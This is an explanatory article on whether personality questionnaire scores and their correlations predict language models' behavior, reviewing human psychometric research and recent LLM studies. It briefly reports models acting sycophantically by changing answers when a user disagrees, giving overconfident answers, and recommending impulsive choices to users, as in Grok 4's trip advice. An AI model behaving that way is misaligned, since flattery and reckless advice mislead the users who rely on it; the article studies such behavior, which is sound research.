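# Do correlations between traits on questionnaires predict correlations in language models' behavior?

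## What does it mean to compare a questionnaire with behavior?

Psychologists measure personality mostly by asking people to rate statements about themselves. They turn the ratings into scores for traits, such as agreeableness or risk-taking, which are tendencies they assume show across many situations. Researchers have been giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since GPT-3. A model's trait scores are broadly the same each time, different models have recognizably different scores, and scores on some traits rise and fall together. But questionnaire answers alone can't show whether a model acts the way it describes itself.

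*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives "I see myself as someone who is cautious" as an example of a broad personality item. Suppose a model rates it 5, for strong agreement, and then plays the Columbia Card Task in a new conversation. Thirty-two cards lie face down, and the player knows how many of them are loss cards. Each gain card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In one version, the player turns one card at a time and can stop after any of them. In another, the player decides in advance how many cards to turn. *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this second version with models. Say the model chooses twenty cards. If three of the thirty-two are loss cards, it has a 4% chance of avoiding them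 all, compared with 59% if it had chosen five.

The model called itself cautious and then took a gamble that it would nearly always lose, but it may still be the most cautious model if every other one takes a bigger risk. To find out whether self-reports (a model's answers to items about itself) carry information about behavior (what it chooses or writes in a task), researchers need to collect both from many models and analyze them statistically.

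### From answers to a trait score

A questionnaire item is a statement that the respondent rates on a scale. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, each completing the phrase "I see myself as someone who" and rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The items cover the Big Five, the most widely used set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

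"Worries a lot" counts toward neuroticism, while "remains calm in tense situations" counts against it. An item that counts against its trait is reverse-keyed, and the scorer flips it by subtracting the rating from 6. Sixteen of the 44 items are reverse-keyed. If a model gives 2 to "worries a lot", 1 to "gets nervous easily", 4 to "remains calm in tense situations" and 5 to "is emotionally stable, not easily upset", the ratings after flipping are 2, 1, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, a low neuroticism score on these four items. Flipping guards against a tendency to agree with every item. A model that answers 4 to everything would score 4 if no items were reversed, but it scores 3, the middle of the scale, if half of them are.

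Some researchers use the probability that a model assigns to each rating instead of its written answer, so random sampling doesn't affect the score. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of agreement (a rating of 4 or 5) and the probability of disagreement (1 or 2). A model that assigns 60% to agreement and 20% to disagreement scores log 3, or about 1.1.

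A trait score makes sense only if the answers to its items correlate with one another, which researchers check with Cronbach's alpha. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of about 0.84, which most psychologists would accept. But even when alpha is high, the answers may be unrelated to what the model does.

### Correlations, factors and loadings

A correlation, written r, expresses how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to 1. For example, four models might have caution scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and turn 18, 10, 16 and 8 cards, respectively. To calculate r, we multiply each model's distance from the average caution score by its distance from the average number of cards, then add the four products to get −12. Dividing by √(5 × 68), which accounts for the spread of both measures, gives −0.65. The models that report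 more caution generally turn fewer cards, although the model that scores 4 turns more than the one that scores 3.

A correlation matrix is a table of such figures for every pair of measures. An invented one for three trait scores might look like this:

| | Caution | Cooperation | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Cooperation | 0.48 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Honesty | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1 |

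All three scores rise together, so they may reflect a single thing, perhaps a general inclination to sound like a good assistant. Researchers call such an unobserved dimension a factor and infer it from measures that rise and fall together. A measure's loading is how strongly it is tied to the factor. Under a single factor, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.6 for caution, 0.8 for cooperation and 0.9 for honesty reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between caution and cooperation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Real correlation matrices never fit this neatly, and describing them usually takes several factors.

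The usual test of whether two sets of measures share a factor is Tucker's congruence, the cosine similarity of their two lists of loadings. If cautious, cooperative and honest behavior had loadings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the congruence with the questionnaire's factor would be above 0.99. With loadings of 0.7, 0.7 and −0.1, it would be 0.66. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) treats 0.95 or more as the same factor. Congruence does not depend on the overall size of the loadings. If every behavioral loading were half the matching questionnaire loading, the congruence would still be 1, although the correlations between behaviors would be only a quarter as large as those between questionnaire traits.

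### The instruments and the tasks

Besides the Big Five Inventory, two human questionnaires come up repeatedly. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) lists 30 risky activities, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income at the horse races, and respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each. The HEXACO inventory adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a version of the Big Five. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four parts of the inventory: sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty.

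The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which also measures risk-taking, is usually paired with the card task. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses whatever that balloon has earned, so more pumps mean more risk. The standard game for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get, say, 3 points each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get fewer points if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

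The conformity test in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is based on Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. The model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. If the model changes its answer, that counts as sycophancy. The paper also adapts the Implicit Association Test. The model pairs words for two social groups with good or bad attributes, and is scored between −1 and 1 according to which group it favors.

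The labels cause the most trouble for honesty. Han and colleagues measure it as confidence calibration: the model answers factual questions and states how sure it is, and they compare its confidence with its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. They also ask for its confidence a second time, on review, and count a shift as a lack of self-consistency, but neither measure involves deceiving anyone.

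Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, test honesty by measuring lying in a sender-receiver game. The sender sees the true payoffs of two options and sends a message about them to a trusting receiver. A sender who expects disbelief can mislead by telling the truth, and *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (2017) covers a variant that prevents this by giving the receiver no choice. Lying is also different from poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model could lie whenever lying raised its payoff and a wildly overconfident one could still never send a false message. A questionnaire score that fails to predict calibration may therefore still predict lying. Honesty-humility, which includes modesty and indifference to wealth, is not quite the same as either.

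Games are also narrow, and some researchers prefer written scenarios. Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 of them, each with two sensible courses of action that differ on one trait, and count how often a model chooses the one that shows more of the trait. In some scenarios the model decides for itself, and in others it advises a user or carries out a task. They then put these percentages and the questionnaire scores on the same scale and measure the gap between them. This gap is a difference in level, which a correlation does not measure. If every model reports 20 points more risk-taking than it shows, the gap is 20 points but the correlation is still 1.

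### Three claims that are easy to run together

A researcher who sets a questionnaire beside behavior may be testing whether scores predict behavior. Do the models that report more caution turn fewer cards? The relevant figure is predictive validity, the correlation between a questionnaire score and the behavior it should forecast, and it concerns one trait at a time. (In people it is usually modest for broad traits.)

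Claiming that the correlations among questionnaire scores match the correlations among behaviors is different from claiming that the scores predict behavior. Testing the first claim means comparing two whole correlation matrices. If self-reported caution goes with self-reported cooperation, for example, cautious play should go with cooperative play. This can be true even when the scores don't predict behavior at all. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on both self-reported caution and self-reported cooperation, but rank 2, 4, 1 and 3 on both cautious and cooperative play in the tasks. The two traits correlate perfectly in both matrices, but the correlation between score and behavior is zero for each trait.

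The strongest claim is that either pattern of correlations can be used to predict what an edit will do. An edit is any deliberate change to a model's trait through prompting, training, or steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations as it runs. If caution and cooperation correlate at 0.48, someone who makes a model more cautious might expect cooperation to rise by about half as much. A change in a trait that the edit did not target is called spillover.

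Matching matrices would not be enough to support that forecast, because a correlation has no direction. The correlation between caution and cooperation is the same whichever trait comes first, but an edit starts from one of the two. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, toward thoroughness and found that it disclosed uncertainty more often. When they steered it toward disclosing uncertainty, it became less thorough. A single correlation could not predict both effects, because they have opposite signs.

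People who edit models would still like to be able to forecast side effects, because measuring them directly takes so much work. According to Ong and colleagues, editors currently discover side effects only after steering a model, and usually on a few hand-picked measures. To measure side effects properly, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts for each of three models and had a judge model score every text on 67 behaviors, which comes to more than eight million scores per model. The Big Five Inventory takes only 44 short answers, and psychologists have already published the correlations between human traits. An editor could use even a rough forecast from such material to decide which side effects to test for first.

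### Across models, across runs, across edited copies

The same two measures can correlate strongly in one dataset and not at all in another, depending on what varies between data points. Contreras gave a questionnaire to 25 models and compared each model's score with human ratings of its writing. This gives a between-model correlation, in which each model is one data point, so the sample is small. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be unlikely to occur by chance, and with eleven it has to reach about 0.60. Running each model hundreds of times makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models in the sample.

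Kocielnik, Han and colleagues instead mainly measure within-model correlations, in eleven models. They compare runs of the same model and test whether runs with higher questionnaire scores also show more of the behavior. To make the runs differ, they vary the sampling temperature (how random the output is), the random seed and the system prompt, or they use persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described character.

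An invented example shows how much the correlation across models can differ from the correlation within one model. In three runs, Model A scores 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on caution and turns 19, 21 and 19 cards. Model B scores 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 and turns 9, 11 and 9. The correlation between caution score and cards turned is zero within each model, but −0.97 when the six runs are pooled, entirely because B is more cautious than A on both measures. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Models with higher average neuroticism turned fewer cards, with a standardized coefficient of 0.63 in the expected direction, but from run to run neuroticism was almost unrelated to the number of cards turned. The result across models rests on only eleven models. If that result holds up, the questionnaire could help a buyer choose between models, but it wouldn't help predict how one model's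 behavior will change from prompt to prompt.

Edited copies of a model provide another kind of data. Traits may correlate across models simply because of who made them. If one developer trains its models to be both careful and polite, and another trains for neither, care and politeness will correlate across models, but making a single model more careful may not make it more polite. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, therefore measure directly how changing one trait affects others. They push a model toward one of 24 traits, using a system prompt, examples in the prompt or either of two kinds of training, and score the result on all the others.

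They also had to account for drift, the change that follows an edit regardless of which trait it targets. If twenty edits with different targets all lower a model's agreeableness by about the same amount, then a fall in agreeableness after cooperation training is not evidence that agreeableness and cooperation are linked. In one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was toward the base model, the version that existed before its developers trained it to be an assistant. A table of trait correlations, whether from people or from finished models, does not include this kind of change.

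## How well do questionnaires predict behavior in people?

Personality questionnaires only weakly predict any single thing a person does. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that the correlation between a questionnaire trait and behavior outside the questionnaire was usually between 0.20 and 0.30. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual ceiling on the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior at about 0.20, which they use as a human benchmark in their work on language models.

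A correlation of 0.20 lets us predict behavior only slightly better than a coin toss. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher questionnaire score will show more of the behavior about 56% of the time. At a correlation of 0.30, the figure is 60%.

Mischel took the low correlations as evidence that behavior depends far more on the situation than trait theories allowed. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, and that psychologists should add up many acts before comparing them with a questionnaire. Suppose a sociability score correlates 0.20 with each of many sociable acts, and the acts correlate 0.15 with one another. The score then correlates 0.41 with the total of ten acts and 0.46 with the total of twenty, because the effects of each particular occasion average out. With these numbers, the correlation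 stays below 0.52 however many acts we add. By the same reasoning, a model's questionnaire score should correlate more strongly with a percentage taken over many written scenarios than with one round of a card game.

Narrower questions also predict behavior better. Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner pooled 185 studies in 2001 and found an average correlation of about 0.47 between what people said they intended to do and what they then did. "I intend to exercise three times next week" is much narrower than a trait item like "I see myself as someone who is energetic". Researchers have begun to ask models about their intentions too.

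### Risk-taking

For risk, one large study lets us compare the two correlation patterns directly. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores. Nine came from behavioral tasks, nearly all with real money at stake, and these included the card and balloon tasks that researchers now give to models. The other eight came from questions about risky things people actually do, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day. The average correlations within and between the three groups were as follows:

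| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The risk-taking tasks correlate very weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. Frey and colleagues ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each task, then averaged each person's ranks. The averages were close to what random rankings would have produced.

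They also found a general factor of risk preference, which accounted for 61% of the variance that their model could explain (itself only 31% of the total). Many of the questionnaires and reported activities loaded substantially on this factor, but the tasks hardly loaded on it at all. A stricter version of the analysis kept only the 13 best-fitting measures, none of which was a task. The only factor that several tasks shared was a narrow one for choices between lotteries. So even in people, the questionnaire and task correlation matrices don't match for this trait. Risk preference looks fairly coherent on the questionnaires, but there is little sign of that coherence on the tasks.

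Combining scores across tasks, as Epstein suggested, would still leave the correlation weak here. If each of the nine tasks correlates 0.06 with a typical questionnaire and 0.08 with each of the other tasks, their total score would correlate only about 0.14 with that questionnaire. Even with unlimited similar tasks, the correlation would reach only 0.21.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in long-running surveys with 358 risk measures and 579,114 respondents. Tasks correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, somewhat higher than in Basel and Berlin, and questionnaires at 0.41. But the average correlations between different types of measure were again around 0.1 or lower.

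### Cooperation

Questionnaires predict cooperation somewhat better. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and corrected each correlation for measurement error, which raises it a little. Honesty-humility, the sixth trait in the HEXACO inventory, correlated 0.20 with prosocial behavior across 80 samples and about 17,000 people. Agreeableness, the Big Five trait that sounds most relevant, correlated 0.12. Extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness all had correlations of zero.

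The highest correlation for any of the 51 traits was 0.26, for social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. But researchers usually measure this trait by asking people to divide money or points between themselves and a stranger, which is much like playing an economic game. This correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the others about whether people's descriptions of themselves predict their behavior.

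An average over six games also hides large differences between them. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who cannot refuse the split. Honesty-humility correlated 0.26 with giving. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and the correlation with these second players' behavior was 0.02. Thielmann and colleagues had predicted this ordering because people low in honesty-humility tend to exploit others, which a dictator can do freely and an ultimatum responder cannot do at all. A trait can only show in a task that allows the relevant behavior, so a researcher who tested honesty-humility on ultimatum responders alone would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire does not predict behavior.

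The correlations between traits and behavior in games were similar whether or not players could win real money. Of the 28 traits with enough data to check, only Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy had clearly different correlations in paid and hypothetical games, and all three correlations were stronger in the hypothetical ones. This makes comparisons with language models easier, because models always play for points they can't spend.

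### Honesty

The clearest link of the three is between honesty-humility and cheating. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 responses. In most of them, participants tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and won a few euros if they reported a winning outcome. They could lie safely because the experimenter couldn't tell which individuals had lied.

Researchers can still work out the share of liars in the group. If a fraction d of people would claim the prize whether or not they won, and the honest ones win with probability p, the share who claim it is d + (1 − d)p. Suppose the chance of winning is one in four and 45% of people say they won. Then d is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 27%. Heck and colleagues let d vary with personality and estimated it at 38.1% for people one standard deviation below average on honesty-humility and 14.8% for those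 one standard deviation above.

They call this a medium to large effect, and it is one for the underlying willingness to lie. But when the chance of winning is one in four, their estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between a person's score and whether that person claims the prize, because many of the people who claim it have really won. So one of the best results in the field falls just below Mischel's range.

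Some honesty-humility items come close to asking about cheating. Heck and colleagues give the example of an item about whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if there were no risk of being found out. The link with cheating isn't just circular, though, because modesty and greed avoidance, which don't mention cheating, predicted it about as well as the fairness items did. The link was also no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the die roll, so people weren't just staying consistent with answers they remembered giving.

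No other HEXACO trait had a noteworthy effect. Big Five agreeableness predicted less cheating, but it added nothing once the analysis included honesty-humility. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) reached the same conclusion with 1,916 people and six agreeableness scales. A study of language models that tests honesty with the Big Five alone leaves out the trait that has best predicted cheating in people. If it measures honesty as confidence calibration, it has no counterpart in this research, which only examines lying for gain.

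### Why the links are weak

Part of the problem is that many of the behavioral tasks don't rank people consistently. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. Reliability measures how closely the differences between people in the first session match those in the second, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). The main task scores had reliabilities from 0 to 0.82, most of them below 0.6. The same students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire, whose five scales had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91.

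These are some of the most dependable experiments in psychology, which is why Hedge and colleagues speak of a paradox. In one, students see a large letter built out of small ones, such as an H made of S's, and are quicker to name the large letter. The group showed this effect strongly in both sessions, yet its reliability was zero. An experiment replicates easily when everyone responds in much the same way, but the small differences that remain between people are then mostly noise. Experimenters had spent decades selecting tasks that produce such uniform responses, which made the tasks bad at telling people apart.

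Unreliable measures shrink correlations, because the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Frey and colleagues retested 109 of their participants after six months and found average reliabilities of 0.68 for questionnaires and 0.46 for tasks. With those values, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.56. Their average correlation of 0.06 between questionnaires and tasks would therefore rise to only about 0.11 with perfectly reliable measures. The gap between questionnaires and tasks also remained when they corrected each pair of measures separately. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate a much lower reliability for risk tasks, 0.25, against 0.61 for questionnaires. With those values, an observed correlation of 0.1 could reflect a true correlation of about 0.26 at most. They also found that reliability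 explained less than 1% of the variation in how well different risk measures agreed.

The weak correlation between questionnaires and cooperation is even harder to explain by noise. Thielmann and colleagues cite retest correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 for behavior in economic games, and correlations of about 0.40 between different games. The games rank people consistently, but honesty-humility correlates only 0.20 with behavior in them.

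Better tasks can remove some of the noise. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which uses data from more than 250 people, found that reliability rises with the number of trials and that some tasks may need several sessions. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions that ranked people reliably in under 100 trials. Repetition is far easier with models, since a researcher can run the card task hundreds of times in fresh conversations. But the paradox can still arise with models. If every model in a sample gives in nearly every time a user disagrees, more repetition won't produce a useful ranking of sycophancy.

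The other explanation is that questionnaires and tasks measure different things. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) argued this as well as the point about reliability. On a questionnaire, people describe what they are typically like over months, in situations they partly choose, whereas a task records how they perform under one set of rules, often while they are trying to do well. Bagaïni and colleagues add that a tightly structured task may override people's ordinary tendencies. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In the behavioral tasks, the relationship averaged zero and varied widely from task to task, which they attribute to how each task presents the choice.

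If that is right, a questionnaire could predict everyday behavior well but not behavior in the laboratory, and there is some evidence that this happens. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which reports from people who knew the participants correlated about 0.5 with the participants' self-reports, but only about 0.1 with behavioral tasks. Self-reported self-control also predicts drug use and financial security better than tasks do. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions by recalling what they have done, in effect adding up many acts.

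We would therefore expect a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and play in one game in people too, so finding one in models doesn't by itself show that models are peculiar. But the defense of human questionnaires doesn't automatically apply to models, because a chatbot in a new conversation usually has no memory of past conduct to consult, and its self-description has no comparable record of agreement with people who know it well. Researchers would have to establish separately that a model's answers reflect its conduct and agree with observers' descriptions. They would also need many more models than they have used so far, since a study needs about 194 to have an 80% chance of detecting a between-model correlation of 0.20. A null result from eleven or twenty-five models cannot show that questionnaires predict behavior less well in models than in people.

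## Do human personality questionnaires predict what models do?

In an early comparison, *Is Self-Knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, Ai, He and colleagues (2024) described a gap between the traits that models claimed on personality questionnaires and their tendencies in realistic scenarios. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues then tested the link with laboratory tasks from psychology and found that trait scores did not reliably predict behavior. Later studies often start from this paper, but its design makes the result weaker than it sounds.

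### Twelve models, five tasks

Han and colleagues tested 12 language models trained to follow instructions. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the other six included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. In separate conversations, it did the card task, the Implicit Association Test, the conformity test and the two confidence measures. Each model completed all of these 27 times, once for each combination of three system prompts (an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions"), three temperatures and three random seeds.

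The expected direction of each association came from research on people, which finds, for example, that extraverts take more risks and agreeable people go along with others more. That research gives a clear direction for 28 of the 30 pairs of trait and task. For each model, a regression tested whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the behavior.

About 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% (roughly 44 of 85, inferred from the figures for individual traits) had the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, agreeableness matched the human direction most often (62%) and neuroticism least often (45%), but neither rate was clearly different from chance.

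Some associations also changed direction between groups of models. When Han and colleagues analyzed the six small models together, higher agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy. In the six large models, it was associated with more sycophancy, as it is in people. Both results were statistically significant.

Qwen3-235B was the exception, with 23 of 28 signs (82%) matching the human direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their margins of error included 50%. Twenty-eight independent coin tosses would produce 23 or more heads about once in 2,200 attempts. The signs are not independent, because the same six scores appear in every task, so a result like Qwen3-235B's is more likely to arise by chance than that figure suggests. The margin of error for Qwen3-235B partly accounts for this and still excludes 50%.

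The version that Han and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 makes the same claims. None of their models reasoned at length before answering. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, by haliseker, reports a small replication with two models that do, in which no trait score predicted sycophancy.

### What could this design detect?

If every score correlated 0.20 with its task, as broad traits do in people at best, only about 17% of the associations would be significant with 27 independent runs per model, so the observed 24% is not low. The directions of the associations are more informative. About 84% of all associations would match the human direction, as would nearly all the significant ones, but Han and colleagues found that about 54% of all associations and 52% of the significant ones did.

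But the human figure of 0.20 comes from comparing different people, whereas these regressions compare runs of the same model. The closest human equivalent would be to test one person 27 times and check whether they gamble less on days when they call themselves slightly more conscientious. We wouldn't expect a strong correlation, because one person's trait scores hardly change from day to day, and most of the change is noise. If only a tenth of the variation in each measure were real, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.10. Instruction tuning reduces the variation further. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction tuning and found that it cut the variation in Big Five scores by 40%.

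It is also unclear what a questionnaire run and a task run have in common beyond a system prompt and a temperature, since they are separate conversations. Sharing a random seed does not make two different conversations alike in character. The regressions adjust for prompt and temperature. If the adjustments work fully, they remove most of what the two runs shared and leave mainly random noise. If they don't, the 27 runs amount to only a few distinct conditions, and any two measures that both react to the system prompt could correlate by accident, in either direction. That could explain why so many associations were significant but only about half matched the direction found in humans.

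Counting signs gives a coefficient barely above zero as much weight as a large one, so many negligible links could hide a few strong ones in the expected direction. Kocielnik and colleagues, who ask about intentions instead of broad traits in a follow-up, also criticize the separate conversations and the weak match between questionnaire and task.

So the study gives good reason not to use a model's questionnaire score to predict how its behavior will vary from run to run. It is much weaker evidence about whether the scores distinguish one model from another, because the main count doesn't include comparisons between models.

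### Questionnaires against written scenarios

Liu and colleagues do compare the two measures at the level of whole models, using their 3,200 scenarios, which cover 20 facets, or narrow traits, from five questionnaires. In one scenario for the organization facet, six bags of groceries are mixed up on the kitchen counter and floor. The model can sort everything now, or leave it in the bags and look for things as it needs them.

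The questionnaire score and the percentage of scenario choices differed by 22.7 points on average, and by 40 points or more in a fifth of cases. Two numbers picked independently and uniformly at random from 0 to 100 would differ by 33 points on average, so the match is poor but not absent.

Noise in the scenarios can't explain the gap. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half, the two halves gave profiles of the 20 facets that correlated 0.93. The profiles did change with the setting, and those from different settings correlated 0.76 on average. The correlation was highest between advice on everyday matters and advice on tasks, at 0.89, and was 0.63 between first-person choices and task work.

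On a typical facet, the highest and lowest of the four settings were 23.4 points apart. If the four percentages are spread roughly like draws from a bell curve, two settings differ by about 13 points on average. The questionnaire is therefore further from behavior than one setting usually is from another. But a single score could not match all four settings even if it matched one exactly, because a model that makes cautious choices in the first person, for example, may still give bolder advice.

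The studies disagree on whether models' questionnaire answers overstate or understate their traits. Liu and colleagues found the largest gap between answers and behavior, 47.5 points, for negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. Models' answers often indicated more of it than their behavior did. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found the opposite for impulsiveness in 25 models. They reworded questionnaire items as statements about the advice a model gives, then wrote scenarios to test each statement. Every model's answers put it in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while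 all ten people asked preferred to wait.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) also found that models' self-reports are too favorable. They wrote short situations for facets of the Big Five, tested them on people and kept the 11 in which behavior correlated with the matching questionnaire score. In each situation, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains it in about 50 words. A judge model scores the number and explanation together on a five-point scale. Of 14 models, 13 had lower neuroticism scores in their self-reports than in their decisions. GLM-5's self-reported score was 1.08, almost the lowest possible, while its decisions scored 3.39.

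Some of this disagreement may come from how the studies scaled their scores. When Liu and colleagues ran seven of their models without any intervention, the models chose the less restrained option in only about a fifth of the scenarios. A model that behaved this way but answered 3 to every questionnaire item would score 50% for impulsiveness on the questionnaire, about 30 points higher than in its behavior. Yang and colleagues adjusted the judge's scores to fit the spread of human scores, which tends to put behavior near the middle. A model whose questionnaire answers are extremely calm will then look more neurotic in its decisions than in its answers. Liu and colleagues also used older open models, while Yang and colleagues included recent commercial ones.

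A small gap isn't always a good sign either. Yang and colleagues average the squared differences between self-report and decision across the Big Five traits. People had a gap of 0.445, equivalent to about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and the models ranged from 0.189 to 2.170. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the lowest figure because its scores on both measures stayed close to 3 and so barely differed from trait to trait.

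### Do the scores at least rank models correctly?

Self-reports can rank models in the right order even when they differ greatly from behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this using only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better option, so that models couldn't simply follow an obvious social norm. The self-reports still often failed to predict how models ranked on behavior.

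This result is harder to dismiss than Han and colleagues' because it compares 25 models with one another and the questionnaire items closely match the scenarios. But the researchers told models to commit to a single option. A model that would normally lay out both sides and let the user decide couldn't do so, even though that might be its most characteristic behavior.

Yang and colleagues publish both scores for each of their 14 models but do not correlate them across models. Their scores give correlations of 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism, and between −0.2 and 0.1 for the other three traits, with an average of about −0.03 across all five. None is significant, so they do not support using the questionnaire to rank models, but 14 models are too few to rule out a correlation as weak as the one in humans.

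### Why the answers look coherent

A model's scores predict little about its behavior, yet it answers the items for one trait consistently. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suggest that this is because models recognize what each item measures. They tested eight open models with two questionnaires for the Big Five and two for ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

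For behavior they used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts toward agreeableness, say, if more agreeable people identify with it more, with a correlation of at least 0.30. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was under each model and averaged the logarithms for each trait or value. They then ranked the traits by these averages and compared the ranking with the one from the questionnaire. The average rank correlations were:

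| | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and replies | Short questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Models' results on different questionnaires agree with each other far better than with the models' replies. In people, the same materials do show a link between questionnaires and replies. Song and colleagues set aside some of the human raters and found that questionnaire profiles predicted which replies those raters would identify with.

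One weakness of this method is that a trait's rank depends partly on how its replies are worded, because almost any model gives short, plain replies a higher probability than long or unusual ones. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for length, and the difference between the columns remained. But the analysis only compares how traits rank within one model, so it can't show whether the more agreeable of two models also favors more agreeable replies.

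Their evidence on recognition is stronger. They showed the models single items and asked whether each one measured a given trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.83 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 0.09 for the queries and replies. They then rewrote the inventory's items to make the trait less obvious, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's item scores before the rewriting and 24% after it. A random grouping would explain about 9%. Rewriting the values questionnaire in the same way had a weaker and less certain effect.

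People can tell what "is talkative" measures, and their answers still predict some behavior, so obvious wording doesn't by itself make an answer false. But the experiment does undermine the use of consistency as evidence, because a high Cronbach's alpha may show only that a model can tell which items belong together and answers them alike. With the less obvious items, agreement between the questionnaires and the replies also rose on average, which suggests that the original wording obscured some of the link.

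### Three results for Qwen3-235B

Three of these studies tested a version of Qwen3-235B, with different results. Han and colleagues found clear agreement with the human pattern only in this model. Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its replies and the long Big Five questionnaire, the highest of their eight models, but only 0.05 with the short one. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 1.541 in the version that reasons before answering, more than three times the human figure. The gap grew with size among their Qwen3 models, from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 0.849 at 32 billion and 1.541 at 235 billion, while Han and colleagues found better agreement in some of their largest models.

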